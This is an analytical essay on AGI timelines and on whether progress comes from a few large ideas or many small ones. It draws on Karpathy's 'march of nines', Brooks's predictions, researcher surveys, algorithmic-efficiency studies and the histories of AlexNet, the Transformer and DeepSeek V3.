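Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that it would take about ten years to make AI agents that could work like an employee or an intern. His experience with self-driving cars had made him distrust demonstrations. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads in 1986, and an early Waymo car gave him a perfect ride around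 Palo Alto in about 2014, but he still didn't consider self-driving solved in 2025.

He calls the work in between a "march of nines". A system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has its first nine, at 99 per cent it has two, and each further nine takes about the same amount of work. If *p* is the chance of success, the number of nines is

n = −log₁₀(1 − p)

If each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, a demonstration that succeeds 90 per cent of the time is only a fifth of the way to 99.999 per cent, or five nines. Karpathy thought his team at Tesla had achieved two or three nines in about five years, or roughly one every two years.

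Long tasks require very high reliability at each step because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent performs each step correctly 99 per cent of the time and a single error ruins the whole task. It will finish a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). With 99.9 per cent reliability at each step, it will finish about 90 per cent of the time, but only about 37 per cent if the task grows to 1,000 steps.

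This is less discouraging than it looks, because a task ten times as long requires only one more nine of reliability. If each nine takes the same effort, steady work will make the longest feasible task grow exponentially. The calculation also assumes that the agent never fixes its errors. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten of them, it gains a nine without getting better at the individual steps. Catching errors is easier in programming, where tests reveal many of them, than in most other work.

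The march of nines, the work of raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% and beyond, is a problem for a small team because rare failures are hard to find. It takes about 100,000 attempts, on average, to see a failure that happens once in 100,000. A company with millions of users gets those attempts from its users, while a team of ten would have to automate them. But an AI might count as AGI long before it was that reliable, since people make mistakes too.

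Karpathy had other reasons for his estimate. Models couldn't use computers well enough, and they couldn't remember what users taught them. He admitted that the number itself was intuition, based on about 15 years of watching predictions succeed or fail. He had once started too early himself, when he worked at OpenAI on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent almost never earned a reward by trying things at random, so it had hardly anything to learn from. Researchers needed LLMs first, so more staff would probably have made little difference.

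Andrej Karpathy changed his mind about AI agents within months. He called them "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later, as the podcast host Robert Wiblin recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Karpathy said they had barely worked before December and had since become reliable, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. One agent built a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, which would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. He thought the models had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence", as The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports.

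Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026). Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that by October he was writing that the most advanced systems could do in weeks what might have taken leading experts years. He has a motive for enthusiasm because his employer sells such systems, but he also sees more of them than most outsiders do.

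Progress in programming has been faster than Karpathy expected. His arithmetic still holds, and even after his reversal he said that agents needed people for direction, judgement and taste. Programming may have added nines of reliability faster than driving did. He had already conceded to Patel that bits were "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

### First steps that looked like most of the way

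In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute blamed four common assumptions for people's repeated expectation that AI will arrive sooner than it does. First, people assume that success at a narrow task is a step on a continuous path to general intelligence. She quotes an old comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards landing on the moon. Second, they assume that whatever people find easy will be easy for machines. Third, they name programs and tests after human abilities, such as "reading comprehension", and then take the names literally. Fourth, they assume that intelligence is all in the brain and needs neither a body nor emotions.

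Melanie Mitchell's "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" (2021) warned that progress on narrow tasks may not lead to general intelligence, that the tasks people find hard are not always the ones machines find hard, and that intelligence may depend on having a body. A single LLM can now write software, translate and solve problems in mathematics, so the path from narrow to general ability has been more continuous than the paper suggested. LLMs do this without bodies, which counts against the strongest version of the third warning. The second warning was right. By the end of 2026 AI had proved theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, yet no robot could be trusted to tidy an ordinary house.

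On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, turned his doubts into predictions with dates. They covered self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he wrote that they had held up well, though he had been "a little too optimistic".

Brooks's most pessimistic predictions about robots look sound. He predicted that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing, using the toilet and getting out of bed, before 2028. In mid-2026, he reported in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had solidly demonstrated even one of these tasks. Nor had anyone shown a robot, even in a laboratory, that could find its way around almost any American home. Brooks knows the difficulties because one of the companies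 he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He expects no robot to seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none to understand people as a six-year-old does before 2050.

Self-driving taxis have come closer to proving Brooks wrong. He predicted that they would reach fifty cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo served five major American cities in 2025, and Brooks expected it to reach its target of ten in 2026. If Waymo doubles its total every year, it will pass fifty in 2029.

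Waymo's driverless cars also rely on people. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent staff so many requests for confirmation at dark signals that a backlog built up, and stopped cars blocked junctions. Waymo said its cars still got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

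Brooks sometimes grades his own predictions generously. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year stays correct for as long as nothing happens, so anyone who picks distant dates can score well. He also predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts LLMs as fulfilling that prediction. But LLMs are a form of deep learning, and he admits he had no idea they were coming. His record is good evidence that machines that work among people will take a long time, but much weaker evidence about programs that do research inside a data centre.

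### Slow use and fast invention

Brooks warns against confusing the speed of research with the speed at which a new technology spreads. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, built a framework on that distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Electricity is one of their examples. Scientists discovered the principles, engineers turned them into products, and then people and companies had to learn to use them. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work, which took decades.

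Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but gradually. Narayanan defended this view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers. He made an exception for a sharp break with the past, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. Even then, he said, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

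Someone could accept all of this and still expect a company to build AGI in 2028. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new model, but the researchers who built it can start using it the same day. Slow adoption would delay AGI only indirectly, for instance if sales grew too slowly to pay for the next data centre.

In his October post, Karpathy roughly estimated that 6 billion people had barely used an LLM, 1 to 2 billion used free tools for simple tasks, and 20 million used the best commercial models professionally in fields such as programming and mathematics. He estimated that only about 5,000 people could use the most advanced systems inside the laboratories. He wrote that most professionals saw "only a modest uplift". If he is right, a laboratory could get close to AGI while most of the economy changed little.

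### How researchers' forecasts have moved

In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In Barfield's *Startups and academics clash* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies, which would make a sample of academics lean towards doubt. Doubting that scaling will be enough also doesn't imply expecting a long wait, because Carmack could share that doubt and still expect someone to find the missing ideas by 2030.

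Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues have run the largest surveys that ask for dates, questioning researchers with papers at leading AI conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The table shows the year by which the combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of each.

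| Survey year | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. The 69-year gap between the 2023 dates for tasks and jobs is harder to explain, because a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job too. Changing the wording shifted the forecast more than seven years of progress did, so the exact years deserve little confidence.

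The 2023 survey also asked about particular achievements. Respondents gave AI an even chance of wiring a new house within 17 years and of proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals within 22 years. They expected solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, to take 27 years, until 2050. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions that each carried a $1 million reward.

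### What the proofs of 2026 changed

In early October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics and to many other problems. In *AI #189*, the blogger thezvi called it the biggest day so far in the history of mathematics. The solutions took an average of three hours of computing per problem, at the level of OpenAI's Pro service.

Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. A wave can focus sharply at one instant, and the conjecture specifies how much smoother it looks over a stretch of time. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. A day after the models found the proof, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets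 a computer check each step.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, also with the help of AI. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and Byrnes had used it in 2025 as an example of a question that stayed open despite a large reward. Researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to solve such a problem about 24 years later than it did, and only after it could wire a house.

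These results show that LLMs can do more than rearrange what people have already written. Karpathy told Patel in 2025 that agents weren't very good at going beyond what exists on the internet, but that is no longer true in mathematics. A sceptic can still say that the new proofs combine known techniques in new ways, but most human proofs do too.

LeCun's position is harder to refute, because he said only that a *pure* LLM can't search for a solution. He had told Manyika that developers can design a system to rate its own work when the output is a program or a proof, since a computer can check it. But his distinction now matters less in practice if an LLM combined with some method of checking can settle famous conjectures.

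Progress has been uneven partly because some tasks are easier to check than others. Karpathy's October post, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 describes in *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, traces the strongest abilities to reinforcement learning. Developers can reward a model automatically when its proof is valid or its code passes a test. Writing and everyday advice have no such objective standard, and they earn AI companies less money.

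Three of the older doubts held up better in 2026. As Brooks expected, robots still can't do ordinary housework or care for people. Models still don't learn on the job and become steadily more useful, as a new employee does. And agents have trouble with long, unsupervised projects. Wiblin noted in July that models could complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day, but still struggled with complex work in the real world. In one experiment, AI managers ran a real café and shop, and had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. In November, Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work.

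Wiblin lists the nature of this gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Closing the gap might take a new idea, as LeCun believes, or only greater reliability. Either way, feedback on messy work is scarce. A computer can check thousands of attempted proofs in a day, but it takes a year to find out whether an AI can run a café for a year. A large company could pay for hundreds of such trials at once, while a small team would need a very good simulator or a method that learns from only a few attempts.

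## Whether progress comes from a few large ideas or many small ones

One team with a very good idea might close the gap between clean and messy work, or thousands of people might close it by each fixing something small. Most other obstacles to AGI could also be overcome in either way, and a small team's chances depend largely on which it is. One team can find a large idea and keep it to itself, at least for a while, but no team can find thousands of small ones alone, and small ideas spread whenever someone publishes a paper or changes jobs.

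Suppose training becomes about 22,000 times as efficient over ten years. That could come from two inventions that each multiply efficiency by 150 (150 × 150 = 22,500) or from a thousand improvements of 1 per cent each (1.01^1,000 ≈ 21,000). A team that kept one of the two inventions to itself would get 150 times as much out of its computers as its rivals, while a team that kept ten of the thousand small improvements would be only about 10 per cent ahead.

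### Hanson's case for many small steps

Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, calls this the question of "lumpiness". Bergal (2019), who interviewed him for AI Impacts, describes it as how much of AI's progress will come from a few big improvements rather than a steady series of small ones. Hanson expects steady, small improvements. After the live debate in 2011, he wrote that his disagreement with Yudkowsky came down to how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general would be.

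One of Robin Hanson's examples in 2008 was Douglas Engelbart, whose team at the Stanford Research Institute demonstrated the computer mouse, linked documents and video conferencing in 1968. The team built tools to improve its own work, much as the AI Yudkowsky envisioned would improve itself, and it had some of the best ideas in the history of computing. Yet it never gained a large lead over other groups, and companies elsewhere made most of the money.

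Hanson returned to the argument in a 2018 blog post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*. He wrote that, according to a vast literature on innovation, most of its value comes from many small advances, and that computer science and AI had followed the same pattern so far. He allowed for exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. He expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but across the whole world rather than inside one project.

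Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. He said citation data could change his mind, because if a field advances in unusually large steps, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations. A review in *Science* had just reported that citations have nearly the same distribution in most disciplines, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year.

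Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit the same curve, but he had no separate figures for it. Citations on that curve are very unevenly distributed. Filippo Radicchi and two colleagues measured its shape in 2008, and their figures imply that the top tenth of papers collects about 44 per cent of all citations. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* therefore goes too far when it says in a summary that academic progress is not lumpy in any field. The data support only the weaker claim that most fields are about equally lumpy.

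The citation data may not support even that, for a reason Hanson raised himself. The most important paper in a field might always get about the same share of the citations, whether it is twice or a thousand times as important as the next. Every field would then have the same citation curve, however lumpy its progress was. Hanson thought this unlikely and suggested checking the value of patents as well. Citations also measure how many people use an idea publicly, so a company that keeps its best idea secret gets none for it.

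### Two thousand person-years of common sense

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, is the longest test of the view that intelligence is mostly accumulated knowledge. His staff wrote everyday facts and rules in a logical language, for instance that people can't be in two places at once. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to read and learn by itself. Rough estimates of the work by Lenat and several other researchers, including McCarthy and Minsky, had ranged from 1,000 person-years to 3,000, which happens to be Turing's figure.

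Lenat led Cyc until he died in 2023. Yuxi Liu, who published a history of the project in 2025, estimates that it took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million and grew to about 30 million statements. Companies and government agencies used Cyc for jobs such as combining databases, but it never learned enough by reading to replace the people typing in statements, and it didn't come close to general intelligence.

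Hanson had defended Cyc in 2008. He found Lenat's main lesson reasonable, which was that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Cyc's failure is evidence against writing the knowledge by hand, but it doesn't settle whether a mind needs a great deal of knowledge. LLMs also depend on an enormous amount. If each of Cyc's statements is counted as ten words, the whole collection came to 300 million words. A model trained on 30 trillion words or word fragments uses 100,000 times as much text.

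Yudkowsky could reply that LLMs succeeded because of a large idea, a good way to learn from text, and that no amount of knowledge entered by hand could have replaced it. Hanson could reply that the learning method would be of little use without the text, which billions of people wrote. Both replies are reasonable. Cyc shows that 2,000 person-years of small contributions can fail when the basic approach is wrong, but it was only one project with one approach.

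### How researchers measure better methods

The record of LLMs is more useful because researchers can measure their algorithmic progress. Suppose one model needed 8 × 10^23 operations to reach a certain test score in January 2021, and another needed 10^23 in January 2023. The requirement halved three times in 24 months, or once every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year.

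Researchers seldom find such a tidy pair, because companies often keep their compute secret and tests go out of use, so they fit a formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that would add up to a gain of about 22,000 times, while the compute developers used grew about a millionfold. They warned that no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000 times.

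A later estimate covers a wider range of abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, and related a model's ability *C* to its training compute *F*:

C = k ln F + b

Here *k* is how much ability rises with compute, and *b* rises as methods and data improve. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The estimate depends heavily on the family used, with one giving a factor of about four and another about twenty. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50.

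We can't tell from these totals whether the gain came from two inventions or a thousand. The totals can also look implausible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar.

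### Taking a modern model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to look for the missing gains. They built a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

| Component | What it does | Gain from the newer version |
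|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 times |
| Optimiser | Decides how to adjust the parameters during training | 1.67 times |
| Position encoding | Tells the model the order of the words | 1.44 times |
| Activation function | Transforms the signals between layers | 1.17 times |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how large the adjustments are at each stage | Under 1.05 times |

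The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues restored four of the older components at once, the result was only 1.33 times less efficient than the modern model, although the separate results implied 3.55 times. They compare this to putting a Model T Ford's engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in the original. Studies that test one component at a time can therefore exaggerate the combined gain from many small ideas.

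They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains changed with scale. They compared Transformers of up to 29 million parameters with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which were common in language modelling before the Transformer arrived in 2017. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the weaker of two performance levels and 29 times as efficient at the stronger. The part of the loss that training can remove fell as C^(−0.093) for Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute. With these exponents, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold, because 10^(1 − 0.067/0.093) is about 1.9.

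The four smaller changes barely changed the slope. But Gundlach and colleagues calculated that correcting how developers divide compute between model size and training text also helps mainly at large scale. Kaplan's 2020 scaling paper had recommended spending most additional compute on a bigger model. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and the amount of text about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. With a hundred times as much compute, the older rule makes the model 29 times as big and uses 3.5 times as much text, while the newer rule increases each about tenfold.

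At about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the extrapolated total gain over an LSTM is about 3,360 times. This is roughly the product of three factors: 352 from the move to the Transformer, 3.7 from the better division of compute, and 2.6 from everything else. The first two account for 3.1 of the total 3.5 powers of ten, or 88 per cent. This is the best evidence so far that a few large changes drove the progress of LLMs, at least in pretraining.

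This result is a long extrapolation, because the largest experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the scale in question. A 25 per cent change in the gap between the two slopes could put the total anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, though the two large changes would still account for most of it. The experiments also left out data, reinforcement learning and everything after 2023. For mixture-of-experts, the design in Davidson's invented example, the estimate was a constant twofold gain taken from other papers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later studies that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations or a twentyfold gain at 10^20, and still growing. If those studies are right, mixture-of-experts is a third large change.

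Better data may account for much of the rest, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) by training small models with each combination of public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, the newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient (a factor of 1.57 a year for six years), well short of 44, the product of the two separate gains.

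This result supports Hanson's view. Improving a text collection takes many modest steps, such as gathering more pages, removing duplicates and training filters to select useful text. But a small team doesn't have to repeat them, because it can download the finished collections. It would have more trouble matching the private data that companies pay experts to write.

### What small experiments miss

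Kaplan's rule shows how small experiments can mislead even a leading laboratory. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models used in the tests. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the newer rule saves about 1 per cent of the compute at 10^19 operations, so a team that never went beyond that scale would have had little reason to prefer it. The saving grows to a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 and 3.4 at 10^22.

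Small builders also gained less from other people's ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10^16 operations, a decade of new ideas may have made training only about 20 times as efficient, less than the 32 times that faster chips would give over ten years. Some ideas also work only at small scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said this of many improvements, and one paper that Forethought cites found that with enough compute it is best not to filter the training text at all.

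More compute can substitute for good judgement. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026. On today's computers, a badly built Transformer might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than the 1,000 times a good one would achieve, but its inventor would almost certainly notice the improvement. A small team with less compute would need a careful comparison to see that the idea worked. A large company might discover it by accident, but so might its rivals, so it would be hard for any one company to keep such an idea to itself.

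A small team still has ways around the problem. It can train models of several sizes and see whether performance improves faster with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues did in three days on eight older GPUs. That would have revealed the Transformer's advantage but not Chinchilla's, because the two rules for dividing compute converge and then diverge as compute grows. Large tests have also become cheaper. At $225 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 10^22 costs about $22,500, so Carmack's $20 million would pay for almost 900. His team could test ideas at the scale of a typical notable model from 2023, but it could not test them at both a ten-thousandth of today's largest budgets and the full size.

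The past may also be a poor guide to what small experiments can find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. If they had had a fixed amount of compute, they might have looked for better ways to use it, as some academic laboratories do. No one has put as much money and talent into that search as into scaling, so nobody knows how much it would find.

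### Byrnes on the history of LLMs

Byrnes draws on the same experiments to defend the small team. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, heavily revised in February 2026, he argues that the Transformer was a very important idea and that few improvements to the core learning method since then have been as valuable. He guesses that all the improvements to that method since 2018 have together raised training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. He thinks the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of how it was estimated. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only built bigger ones, the statistics would still have shown steady algorithmic progress, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have grown as the models got bigger.

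He puts the other improvements in separate groups. Some make it practical for a model to handle long documents, which he thinks is important but can't quantify. Others fit the software to a particular set of chips. That work never ends, because the chips keep changing, but its gains are limited, because no chip can be busy more than 100 per cent of the time. He also counts better data separately, as he does changes such as reinforcement learning that give a model new abilities.

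Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small program by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this might come from a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for better data, which multiply to 600. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so the match is evidence only that his account is possible. He also says he has never trained an LLM and is not an expert on the subject.

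Byrnes is mainly interested in what happens after someone discovers a new paradigm. One view, which he associates loosely with Christiano, is that researchers quickly get close to the best performance that their data and hardware allow. The other is that there are a great many improvements to find, which take thousands of person-years and together make an enormous difference. If the first view is right, a team that has found the "simple core" has little left to improve, and a large company can't overtake it by putting more work into refining the idea. Byrnes thinks LLMs support the first view, though he doesn't consider the comparison strong evidence.

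A commenter on the first version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that Byrnes should have counted reinforcement learning and similar training as efficiency gains, since they let a small model match a much larger one trained without them. The objection is serious because reinforcement learning may have produced the biggest leap of recent years, long after the Transformer. It looks like another large idea, which supports Byrnes's view, but it also shows that developers were far from the limit of what their models could do.

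Patel and Han think the main value of the work on models since 2019 was to make huge training runs possible, by stopping them from running out of memory or breaking down halfway. This work took many people, and efficiency measures mostly leave it out. Byrnes can answer that a brain-like AGI won't need huge runs, but that depends on his untested estimate that one gaming GPU would be enough.

### Sudden jumps, and how long a lead lasts

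Other technologies give a rough idea of how often progress jumps. In a study of 37 technological trends finished in 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate, and 53 that caused smaller or less certain jumps. Jumps are therefore uncommon, but they do happen. The study can't give a true base rate, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

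Several of the ten jumps have little to do with clever ideas. The steamship Great Eastern and the George Washington Bridge were far bigger than anything before them because somebody paid for them, which is closer to the large-company view. Nuclear weapons needed both a new idea and a vast project. They raised the power of explosives by about as much as 7,000 years of earlier progress. A commenter on *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* pointed out that the first bomb took many small steps, and that there was no nuclear explosion until the last was in place. A jump in results therefore doesn't have to come from a single idea.

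The closest case to a small team's breakthrough is the superconductor YBCO, which carries electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier materials. Small groups at the universities of Houston and Alabama discovered it in early 1987, building on work at IBM in Zurich. Laboratories around the world reproduced it within weeks, so the discoverers couldn't keep the advance to themselves.

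Much the same happened with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures and attributes it to these models. The Rosetta Stone paper's data show the pace nearly doubling from about April 2024. That was a few months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, and the paper's method often detects speedups that did not happen, so the timing is uncertain. DeepSeek came close to o1 within months and with less compute. One large idea therefore seems to have sped up the whole field without giving OpenAI a long lead.

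Companies keep some useful methods to themselves. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They estimated that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times. Some of Microsoft's advantage may come from distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of stronger ones, since the estimate leaves out the compute used to train those stronger models. Among models from the same developer, those near the top were about 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom, so even a company with a good method doesn't benefit equally from it every time.

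These private advantages mattered most for small models. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance, so a small team with a secret method would still be far behind the leaders. However, the data end in March 2025, and Kaplan has since said that most of the recent gains came from algorithmic progress.

Teams behind the leaders may also catch up faster than the usual estimates suggest. Those estimates mostly track the leading models, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls once someone has achieved it. The 60 in the title is one of its averages, and the author's overall guess for the following year was about 20 times, with a range of 2 to 200. At 20 times a year, a team could spend $10 million to match a model that cost $200 million to train a year earlier.

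A small team with a large idea would therefore probably have months before others caught up. That is too little time to build a lasting business, but it might be enough to build AGI if Byrnes is right about how little work remains after the discovery. If that work took two years, his upper limit, a rival who started three months later with more staff could still finish first. The discoverers could count on winning only if the work took them a few weeks.

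## What small teams have built, and what they borrowed

Three people built the neural network that set off the current boom in AI, and eight wrote the paper behind today's LLMs. Both groups relied on public data and on chips that others had designed, and rivals soon used their ideas. Some later teams have matched well-known models for less than a thousand dollars, but nearly always after somebody else had built the original.

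### AlexNet and the Transformer

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in an annual image-recognition contest. Each program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses per photograph. The Toronto entry missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Training one network took five or six days on two Nvidia gaming cards, which sold for about $500 each. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven such networks.

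Three people with $1,000 of hardware come close to the small team Byrnes imagines. But the photographs came from ImageNet, a public collection built by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues, who hired about 49,000 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs to help label its 14 million pictures. LeCun and others had developed this type of network in the 1980s, and Nvidia had spent years making its cards easy to program for scientific work. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton showed that the old design worked very well once it was large enough, and added newer methods that made it learn faster and generalise better. In the next year's contest, most of the best entries used the same kind of network.

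Eight people working at Google introduced the Transformer in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Their larger model translated English into German better than any earlier system. It trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,300 at $2 an hour. That excludes salaries and the many variants they tried, which Google paid for. The translated sentences it trained on were public. Attention, the mechanism that lets a model give more weight to the most relevant words, came from a 2014 paper by three researchers in Montreal and Bremen. The Google team's main idea was to drop the older components around attention and use it almost alone.

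A few people at Google had one of the most valuable ideas in the field, but Google didn't profit from it as much as it might have. Four people at OpenAI used the design for GPT-1 the following year, and OpenAI took the lead when it released ChatGPT before Google had a comparable product.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight model, and a month later R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Investors noticed how little V3 had apparently cost, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

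The famous figure is a simple multiplication. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia's H800 chips and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the run would have taken about 57 days. The price is an estimate of what someone else would have paid to rent the chips for those hours, not rent that DeepSeek paid.

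The number of GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to estimate that such a model would need 2.5 million GPU-hours. It put the cost at $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing. V3's training was therefore consistent with the usual scaling laws. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one word, so running it takes about as much computation as running a much smaller model.

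DeepSeek stated openly that the figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research or small test runs, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out. It also leaves out salaries. If the final run took the same share of research computing as final runs did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax (about 10 to 23 per cent), DeepSeek's research computing for V3 would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. This is a rough guess, since DeepSeek may have been more economical than those companies, or less so.

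The company was much bigger than the bill suggests. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H800 and H100. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek had invested about $1.6 billion in servers, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. Those servers last for years and do other work, so that isn't the price of V3 either. But a company that can draw 2,048 chips from a pool of tens of thousands has far more resources than one with only $5.6 million.

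The V3 report lists about 200 people, a small staff by the standards of OpenAI or Google. Most of them had gained experience on DeepSeek's earlier models. Interconnects judged that only three to five other laboratories had carried out many of their engineering tricks well. DeepSeek also borrowed the Transformer, the basic idea of mixture of experts, and an enormous amount of text that other people had written. V3 is good evidence that a few hundred skilled people can do without the largest budgets, but it provides very little evidence about what ten people could do.

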